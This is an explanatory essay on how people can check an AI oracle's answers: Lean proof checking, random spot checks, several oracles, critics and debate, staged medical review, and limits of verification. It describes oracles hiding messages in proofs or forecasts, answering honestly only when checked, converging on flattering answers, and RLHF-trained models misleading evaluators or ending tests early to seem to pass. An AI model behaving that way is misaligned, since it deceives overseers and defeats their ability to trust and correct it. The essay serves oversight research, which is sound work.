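According to an argument on LessWrong, even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could get people to carry out its own plan. The oracle answers honestly until people trust it completely, and by then it has worked out a procedure that would achieve its goal. Because any finite procedure can be written as a string of zeros and ones, the oracle can deliver it by answering questions such as "Is the first bit 1?" People who trust the oracle then follow the procedure.

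Yes-or-no answers can encode any plan, but somebody has to ask for the bits and decode them. A "yes" to a question about vaccine demand doesn't become part of a computer program unless someone records it as a 1. The argument also lacks a reason for the oracle to encode a plan. If its reward ends with each question, it gains nothing from a plan that succeeds thousands of questions later.

But a user could supply the missing steps on purpose. He could tell the oracle what program he wanted and ask for it one bit at a time. A ten-kilobyte program has 80,000 bits, so a script that asked ten questions a second would have it in a little over two hours. The yes-or-no limit would not stop him unless the owner also limited the number of questions or noticed that he was assembling a program.

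### Comparing the formats

The fewer answers a format allows, the less room the oracle generally has to steer its readers, but it also matters which choices the format leaves to the oracle.

| Format | Possible answers | What the oracle can still influence | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | Close decisions, and how it reads an ambiguous question | Any sign of confidence, and all reasons |
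| Probability in whole per cent | 101 | Decisions with a threshold, and events that react to the forecast | All reasons |
| Ranking of ten options | 3,628,800 | Which options people consider seriously | The size of the gaps between options, and all reasons |
| Formal proof | No fixed limit | Messages hidden in the choice of steps | Most questions outside mathematics |
| Free text | No practical limit | Selection, framing, emphasis and flattery | Very little, though it takes longest to check |

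Even though it is short, a ranking of ten options has more possible versions than a sequence of twenty yes-or-no answers. If the council will consider only the top option, it can ask for that alone and cut the number of possible answers to ten.

Probabilities are easy to restrict with little loss of accuracy. An oracle could hide a message in the last digits of a forecast with six decimal places. Rounding the forecast to the nearest 5% leaves only 21 possible answers and raises the expected quadratic penalty by less than 0.001.

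A formal proof can be correct and still contain a hidden message, because its author can add unnecessary steps or choose between equivalent ones. Commenters on *Contest* suggested asking for the shortest proof, which leaves the author fewer choices. Owners could also let a simple program check the proof and show people only whether it passed. People could then rely on the result but would learn nothing from the method used to prove it.

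Short answers are most useful when something is hard to find but easy to recognise. In a *Contest* entry called "Bug Finder", the oracle names a place in a computer program and a type of fault, and experts look there. For a program of 10,000 lines and four types of fault, there are 40,000 permitted answers. Checking an answer would take the experts an afternoon, and could save them months of searching if it is correct. The oracle could still point to a minor fault to draw attention away from a serious one.

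A short answer about a bridge also leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to check the advice. Suppose the oracle recommends repair because it assumes the river will stay below the 1987 flood mark. An engineer who reads three pages of reasoning may notice that the river has passed that mark twice since. If she sees only the word "repair", she has to redo the whole analysis to find the mistake.

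But those three pages also give the oracle room to persuade, and having such room probably helped the AI beat the debaters. The council could give the full reasoning to an engineer who has no vote, and show the councillors only the recommendation and a list of the errors she finds. The reasoning might still mislead her, but she can check its claims better than the councillors can.

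## How can an answer be checked before anyone acts on it?

An engineer who reviews an oracle's reasoning still has to trust much of it, because she can't repeat every measurement and calculation behind it. A formal proof requires the least trust, since a simple program can check every step.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A person or an AI states a theorem in Lean and writes a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

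The author of a proof could still try to cheat by tampering with the check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as malicious ones, and recommends a strict procedure for both:

1. People write a file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank.
2. The oracle returns a file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. A tool called comparator builds the oracle's file in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, so that code hidden in the file can't interfere with the check.
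4. Comparator confirms that the theorem, along with every definition it uses, is exactly the one people wrote.
5. Several independently written kernels check the proof, and comparator confirms that it assumes only the permitted axioms.

A hole in the sandbox or a bug shared by all the kernels could still let a bad proof through, but the oracle would have to find one.

The procedure saves the most work when the theorem is short and the proof is long. In 2026 Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, the proof is 13 million lines long and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody is going to read that much, but the theorem itself takes only a few lines, and anyone who can read them knows what Claude proved. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) quotes those lines in full. The theorem is that if *a*, *b*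 and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The word "positive" is essential there. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version without it. This version is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it would pass.

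A misstatement is more dangerous when it makes the theorem easier to prove but leaves it true, because the proof will pass. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists ways this can happen when an AI translates a claim into Lean. The translation may add a condition, weaken the conclusion, reverse an implication or substitute a different claim that happens to be provable. Suppose a town wants proof that its lifting bridge's software never raises the deck while cars can still drive onto it. The oracle proves that the software never raises the deck while the barrier sensor reads "open". The proof is valid, but the deck can still rise under a car if the sensor sticks on "closed".

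In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the code beside the paper might easily have assumed so. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

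Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. An AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a garbled classification would probably be false and so impossible to prove. That is decent evidence, but weaker than reading the statement. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) therefore tells mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI writes all their proofs. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of AI translations, warns that people still need to verify that the formal and informal statements match.

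The explanation that accompanies a proof needs to be checked separately. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong argument for a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected it without saying so and returned a correct proof. A reader who saw only that the Lean code passed would have concluded that the written argument was sound.

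They found subtler mismatches between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Lean still confirms the theorem, but an engineer who used the paper's sharper estimate for another purpose would be relying on an estimate that no machine had checked.

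Translation can also make a correct answer look wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them. Of 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. Owners who blamed the oracle for every failed check would reject many correct answers.

### What the lattice results meant

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results from an internal version of Claude. Lattice cryptography protects secrets with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because quantum computers could break older methods. Three of the papers support its security. The fourth describes a quantum attack on a family of lattices that includes the kind used in two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys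 and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM.

Lean confirmed that the proofs follow from the formal statements, but Anthropic says that only AI models have compared those statements with the papers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post by Richard DeMillo, also distinguishes between checking the proofs and checking the statements, and links to a file of "departures" in Anthropic's repository.

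Even a perfect match would not have told a bank whether to change its encryption. Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their verdict appeared the same day in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Ignoring minor factors, the attack takes about

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

steps, where *n* is the size of each structured component of the lattice, *k* is the number of components and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed and *n* grows, this number rises much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing *k*. For their smallest versions, the panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is vastly worse than attacks already known.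 The theorem is correct, and for now it gives nobody a practical way to break the standards.

The panel expected the attack to improve. It recommended using the highest security level that each application can support and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told companies already using the standards to do nothing yet, because they were more likely to lose secrets through a mistake in a rushed change. Lean could not have produced either piece of advice. The cryptographers used AI models to help estimate the computing resources the attack would need, so their judgment also depended partly on AI.

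The panel also urged AI companies to publish what they had tried and which systems had resisted attack. Without that information, a series of correct proofs can still be selective, like the four engineers' reports in favour of repairing the bridge, which were all accurate.

An answer is easier to judge if people can try it out. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that an attack like this, which runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme from the American selection process on 29 July.

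### Random spot checks

Most answers come with neither a proof nor a program to run. A health ministry that gets 100,000 answers a year can't have experts examine them all, but it can examine a random sample. If a share *p* of the answers is bad, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 0.3% of the answers were bad, the chance of finding none in 1,000 checks would be about 5%. If the experts check 1,000 answers and find nothing wrong, the ministry can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of its answers are bad. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately the same limit. This assumes that the experts recognise every bad answer they check. If they notice only half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.6%.

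A limit of 0.3% still allows up to 300 bad answers a year. That may be acceptable for questions about opening hours, but it is much less reassuring if the danger lies in a single answer. If one answer in 100,000 is bad, there is only a 1% chance that it is among the 1,000 the experts check. They would have to check 95,000 to have a 95% chance of catching it. A system that steered its users only when a great deal was at stake would produce this pattern, giving thousands of good answers and a single manipulative one.

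The ministry can do better by having its experts check every answer that could lead to something irreversible. If there are 200 of these, the experts could use the other 800 checks on a random sample of the rest. The rest still need sampling because whoever decides which answers are dangerous will sometimes be wrong.

This arithmetic fails if the oracle can tell which answers will be checked. It could then answer those questions honestly and use its other answers to manipulate people, and 1,000 clean checks would reveal nothing about the remaining 99,000 answers. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar until regulators exposed it in 2015. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, so the cars passed the tests but exceeded the limits on the road. Drawing the sample after the oracle has replied, as Armstrong suggests, prevents the simplest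 version of this trick. The checked questions also have to look like the others. If the experts prefer questions about past winters because they know the answers, the oracle may learn that questions about the past are more likely to be checked.

Checks can also deter an oracle from giving bad answers if they affect its reward. When people check 1 answer in 100, an oracle that weighs gains against losses will avoid a bad answer only if it would lose more than 99 times as much by getting caught as it would gain by getting away with it.

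### Asking several oracles

A ministry with access to several oracles can put the same question to each of them separately. Whenever they give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, and the experts know which answers to check. This takes much less expert time than checking a random sample, but it catches only the errors that the oracles don't share.

Suppose three oracles each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if half of each oracle's errors come from a shared source, such as the same mistaken textbook, all three fail together on 5% of questions, and adding more oracles of the same kind can't bring the majority's error rate below 5%. Today's models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got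 a test question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Oracles might coordinate on a lie as well as make honest mistakes. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that such coordination would be hard for oracles that cannot communicate. A question about a bridge's foundations has countless false answers but only one true one, so an oracle trying to match the others does best by telling the truth. Game theorists call the true answer in this case a Schelling point, meaning a choice people can converge on without communicating. For example, two strangers who had to meet in New York without arranging a place might both go to Grand Central Station, because each would expect the other to think of it.

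Oracles rewarded for agreeing with each other could also converge on an answer that isn't true. If the mayor's question makes it obvious that she wants a new bridge, each oracle can predict that the others will recommend one, and can do the same without any engineering analysis. They could settle on that answer just as easily as on the truth, and the mayor would take their unanimous advice as strong confirmation.

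People can make oracles less likely to converge on flattering answers by keeping their own preferences out of the question and mixing in questions whose known answers are unwelcome. They can also use Hudson's zero-sum scoring instead of rewarding agreement. Oracles from different developers, trained on different data, are less likely to share a bias than three copies of one model.

### Critics and debaters

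When two oracles disagree, the council has to decide which to believe, and it may understand the subject less well than either. One solution is to have an AI look for flaws and leave people to judge whether each flaw is real. Checking that page 12 of a survey contradicts page 3 is much easier than finding the contradiction.

OpenAI has trained models to help people find flaws in AI answers. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. However, the models could often identify a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People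 working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

A critic has no opponent, so nobody answers its own mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest in *AI safety via debate*:

1. Two AI systems get the same question and defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack any claim the other has made.
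3. The argument narrows to the claim they most disagree about, until it is simple enough for a person to settle.
4. A human judge picks the winner, and the loser loses as much reward as the winner gains.

In the bridge case, one system might argue that a repair will last twenty years. The other replies that the piers are rusting, and the first answers that they have lost only three millimetres of steel. The second then cites page 12 of the survey, which says that they lose three millimetres every year. A councillor can check that claim against page 12 without knowing anything about steel.

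The debate proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger than the class of questions with short, checkable proofs. A typical example is working out who wins a complicated board game. A full proof would have to cover an enormous number of possible moves, while a debate follows only one line of play.

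Debate is also particularly useful against omissions. A single adviser biased towards replacement can leave out the closure of the road to the hospital, but an opponent defending repair would gain by mentioning it. Debate helps much less with facts that hurt both sides. If a ferry would be cheaper than either bridge, neither debater has a reason to say so.

### Does debate help human judges?

The first experiments with people were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave readers one argument for each of two answers to hard questions about a long text, and found that the arguments did not help them answer correctly (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about stories that the judges could not read,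 except for short quotations the debaters showed them. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they consulted a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In the debates, 46% of the judges' errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which more capable debaters would make less often. With a single adviser, 52% of errors came from the adviser hiding the relevant evidence, which a more capable adviser would do more often. This suggests that as the systems become more capable, debate may improve while relying on one adviser gets riskier.

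Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with AI models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. These judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on every task. They also did clearly better with a debate than alone when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks.

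Those judges had no stake in the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about Covid-19, on which many of them had strong opinions. People who read a debate between two AI systems were 10% more accurate overall than people advised by a single system. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream views but only 4.7% for sceptics. A councillor who has campaigned for a new bridge is probably more like the sceptics than like the readers of unfamiliar stories.

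A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps and challenge its opponent to find the bad one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes that the opponent give each step a probability instead. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one, if the argument is stable enough that small changes in those probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. The proof applies to idealised players, and the paper doesn't test the result with human judges.

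Debate experiments also usually use questions with a known right answer, such as questions about a story, but nobody has an answer key for whether the council should replace its bridge.

### Staged review in Utah

Human review doesn't have to stay at the same level for ever. On 5 October 2026 a pilot approved by the state of Utah began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how oversight loosens:

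| Patients | What a doctor does | What happens to a bad prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The doctor can stop it before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may already be using the treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Probably nobody notices unless it is in the sample |

The formula for spot checks roughly shows what each stage can establish. If the doctor finds nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the limit falls to 0.6%. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 prescriptions would have about a 5% chance of turning up among those 500.

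This schedule seems reasonable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, much like a low-bandwidth oracle, and a patient who gets a rash can usually stop using the cream. It would be reckless for chemotherapy, where an undetected error rate of 3% could kill people. The number of cases in each stage should therefore depend on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

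The weekly sample mainly guards against new faults. If the doctor checked 20 prescriptions a week and a new fault made 1 in 20 prescriptions wrong, she would have a 64% chance of seeing it in the first week. If the fault affected only 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 2%. By this stage the system is no longer an oracle in the strict sense, because in most cases nobody decides whether to follow its answer.

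### Checks for influence

A doctor reviewing a prescription looks for mistakes. An answer that steers the council may not contain any, so detecting the steering takes a different kind of check.

One precaution is to separate the reviewer from the decision-maker, as with the engineer who reads the full reasoning but has no vote. This works better if she writes down her own estimate before she reads the oracle's, because people often see what they expect. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years earlier, and said it was a pair that the FBI was known to have matched wrongly. Four of the five changed their verdict. The study was tiny and did not involve AI, and there seems to be no published experiment on whether separating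 the two roles protects a council from a persuasive oracle.

Another precaution is to restate the answer neutrally. A clerk who doesn't know which option the oracle prefers could give each option the same amount of space, report both the successes and the failures, and move conditions such as "provided the river stays below the 1987 flood mark" to the front. Some evidence for this comes from research on framing, such as Kühberger's fuller wording of the disease problem. *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat et al., 2008) found that people who first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment were no longer swayed by the wording.

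Restating an answer neutrally may help less against a persuasive AI. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasiveness rose with the number of claims, and a neutral summary that keeps every claim keeps most of that influence. The summary also can't restore a fact the oracle left out.

Asking for the best case for the rejected option deals with omissions more directly, and related methods have done well in tests. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) brought a used car to German car experts and suggested a high or low price before asking what it was worth. The suggestion influenced the experts' estimates much less if they first had to think of reasons the price might be wrong. In the debate experiments, which are closer to the oracle's situation, judges did better with an argument for each side than with one adviser.

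The oracle that made the recommendation is a poor choice to write the opposing case. If it favoured repair, it could describe replacement as half-heartedly as the chatbots described the unsponsored eBooks. A second system, rewarded only if the council changes its mind, has an incentive to argue the opposing case well but also to exaggerate, so the first oracle should get a chance to reply.

Flattery needs another check, because a flattering oracle favours whichever option the user seems to want rather than always the same one. Two councillors can ask the same question in separate conversations, one hinting that she wants a repair and the other that he wants a new bridge. If each gets the recommendation he or she hinted at, the council has learned only that it shouldn't rely on the oracle for this question. Researchers measure flattery in chat models in a similar way, by changing the user's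 stated opinion and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

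## When does checking fail?

All these checks work only if a person or program can recognise a bad answer by examining it. Checking an answer often takes much less work than producing it. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, for example, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this would still be true of answers from a system far more capable than its reviewers.

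### Could people check an answer that mattered?

Yudkowsky thinks it would not. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about what he calls a pivotal act, meaning something big enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues roughly as follows:

1. The AI is smarter than people in the field it is working on, so it considers options that they would never think of.
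2. Its output takes effect in the real world, which nobody fully understands, so people can't foresee the consequences by reading the output.
3. If people can't already carry out the pivotal act themselves, the AI's plan must rely on something about the world that they don't know.
4. Without that knowledge, they can't work out everything the plan would do.

He concludes that people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world. He adds that an AI could choose its outputs to deceive whoever inspects them. He compares the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century who wouldn't understand why an air conditioner produces cold air, even if they were shown a correct design.

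They could, however, build one in an empty barn and feel the air. People can test many things they don't understand, but a test reveals only what somebody thinks to measure. Manufacturers began filling cooling machines with CFCs around 1930. More than 40 years later, in 1974, two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, replied the same year that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every research field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can confirm that a theory explains their measurements far more easily than they could have invented it, and anyone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works.

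Critics objected that these examples involve people who are trying to succeed. Someone who wants to mislead can put all their effort into one flaw, while the reviewer has to look everywhere. Christiano accepted that someone could build computer hardware that only seemed useful, but thought this would be harder than building useful hardware. He also expected that people could easily recognise a good argument that the hardware was useless. But checking seems to get harder as the author gets better. In one set of tests where AI models graded one another's answers, they detected weaker models' mistakes more easily than stronger models' mistakes.

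In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses household objects as evidence against Christiano's view. He predicts that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a defect that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such defects. He gives the example of a desk, chair and screen that force his neck into an awkward angle, which he doesn't notice but which causes pain much later. He expects people who delegate AI safety research to AI to get work with similar flaws.

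One commenter replied that it is still easier to find out whether a chair is comfortable than to build one. Wentworth answered that a single property that people can't check can cause disaster if their survival depends on it.

Christiano compares the work of checking an answer with the work of producing it. To some extent, this is a different question from whether checking will catch the harmful answers, which is what an oracle's owner needs to know. An engineer might check a bridge design in a tenth of the time it took to draw and still miss a fault that makes the bridge collapse.

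### A proof, a drug, a program and a policy

A formal proof is Christiano's best case. Because a program can check every step of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people can rely on the result without knowing everything the AI worked out. Proofs checked only by people are less reliable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. He had made an honest mistake, and mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before one of them found the error.

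Doctors can test a drug candidate without understanding how it works: they give some volunteers the drug and others a dummy pill. But the trials take years, whereas an AI might propose the molecule in an afternoon, so most of the work of finding a good drug is checking it. Trials also miss rare and slow harms. If a side effect kills 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one such death. Doctors prescribed the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women for about thirty years before researchers linked it, in 1971, to a rare cancer in the women's daughters.

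Whether people can check a large program depends on what they want to know about it. Christiano thinks reviewers can judge software fairly easily if they can use it, read a clear explanation and run good tests. That seems right for checking whether a hospital's booking system books appointments correctly. Security is harder to judge, because one weak line can let an attacker in and no set of tests covers every input. Writing a complete specification for a computer to check the program against can take as much work as writing the program. However, a second system can search for weaknesses on the reviewers' behalf. If it finds a way in, it can demonstrate the attack on a test copy, and anyone can see whether it succeeds. If it reports that it found nothing, that is much weaker evidence about the program's security.

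Economic policy is the strongest example in support of Wentworth's doubts. Suppose an oracle recommends that a country raise its pension age and cut income tax. An economist could draft such a proposal in a week, but nobody could check it that quickly. The effects would take decades to appear and would be mixed with those of wars, inventions and other laws. A trial in one town would not show any effect on national wages and prices. Even afterwards, people might disagree about whether the policy had succeeded, depending on whether they cared more about growth or poverty. Reviewers can still check the arithmetic and the historical examples, but a competent oracle would get those right whichever policy it favoured.

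### Is a general test for harm impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that a perfect test for harm is mathematically impossible. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. Their own proof goes as follows:

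1. Suppose there is a checker that always finishes and always reports correctly whether running a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T*, sealed off so that it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* and, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program is harmful if *T* stops and harmless if it doesn't, so the checker's verdict on the new program reveals whether *T* stops.
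5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

For example, *T* could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To judge whether the new program is harmful, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists. Rice's theorem extends the impossibility from harm to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

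The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Particular programs may still be easy to check, and hard ones may be checkable with enough work. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about forty tiny programs that mathematicians believed would run for ever but couldn't prove it. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, without a general method for solving the halting problem.

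An oracle's answer is also usually text, not a running program. There are finitely many texts of up to a thousand pages, so in principle a table could give the correct verdict on each one. Nobody could write that table, because nobody knows what each text would lead people to do. But this is ignorance about the world, the difficulty in Yudkowsky's second step, not a limit of computation. The proof is most relevant to an oracle when its answer contains a program that people intend to run.

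Engineers avoid the halting problem by verifying only restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues think this cannot work for a superintelligence, because a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would have to take the state of the world as input and be able to run any program. They may be right about the machine, but its owners could still restrict the form of its answers.

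They could also require the oracle to explain why its program is safe. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato's *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* proves a version of Rice's theorem for the tools programmers use to examine code. It also formalizes the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone else has supplied. If that carries over to oracles, reviewers should ask for the safety argument along with the program instead of trying to construct one themselves.

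### What does it cost to reject whatever can't be verified?

A reviewer can reject an answer without deciding whether it is harmful. If she can't tell whether a program will ever stop, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. As long as she accepts only programs she has verified to be harmless, she will never accept a harmful one, and the impossibility proof doesn't rule this out.

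Reviewers who reject every answer they can't verify will reject some good answers as well as the harmful ones. Suppose an oracle gives 1,000 answers, of which 990 are good and 10 are harmful, and its reviewers can verify 600 of the good ones. They reject all the harmful answers along with 390 good ones. Those 390 are probably among the most valuable, because answers that rely on something the reviewers don't know are the hardest for them to verify. A health ministry might reject a correct warning about a new flu strain because it can't verify the warning, and then order too little vaccine.

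Yudkowsky thinks this policy would protect people only from their own AI. He writes that a sponge does nothing dangerous either, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. This objection is much weaker for a town council that needs good advice about a bridge and isn't trying to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Sending answers back also gives a hostile oracle more attempts. If reviewers mistakenly accept 1% of harmful answers, and the oracle can submit a new version after every rejection, it has a 63% chance of getting one accepted within 100 attempts. With a limit of three attempts, the chance would be about 3%. Both figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

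### When a model learns to convince its reviewers

Reviewers become less reliable if the system they are checking has learned from their verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using the standard training method of the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the first model is trained to earn high ratings from the second.

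Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts. The model chose between two options and argued for its choice. The evaluators had the text but only three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged programs written by another model. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The students tended to try only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them in training by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

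Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, using different ratings. The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions on each task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings from a public site for comparing chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
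| Questions, with ratings of arguments about similar texts | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, with the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | Up 18.3 points |

The answers barely became more accurate. In the second row, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers to the same questions had become more convincing.

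Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The question-answering models learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model's code became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. One detection method was almost perfect at spotting flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into another model, but it did no better than chance on these unintended flaws.

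These models were small even for 2024, and nobody can read several thousand words carefully in three minutes. The experiment therefore measured hurried review by people who could not check most of what they were told. Khan and colleagues found the opposite in their debate experiments, where human judges were more accurate when the AI debaters were more persuasive. One likely reason is that their judges also heard from an opposing debater, which gained by exposing false arguments.

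Later work found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but also made misleading language more common. On political questions, the model used vague wording and empty rhetoric more often. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, increased less, but it is the kind of steering an oracle's owner should worry about most. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences passes into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

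Invented references are a simple example of this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the only way to tell an answer that looks sourced from one that is sourced is to check the source. Checking takes a lot of work, so training on people's preferences usually doesn't include it.

An oracle's owners can protect their final reviewers by never training the oracle on those reviewers' verdicts. They should also avoid keeping whichever version of the oracle the reviewers reject least often, since it may be the most convincing rather than the most accurate.

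### Does it help to read the model's reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text can reveal things that the answer leaves out. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which an AI cheated by ending its tests early so that it seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the AI's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

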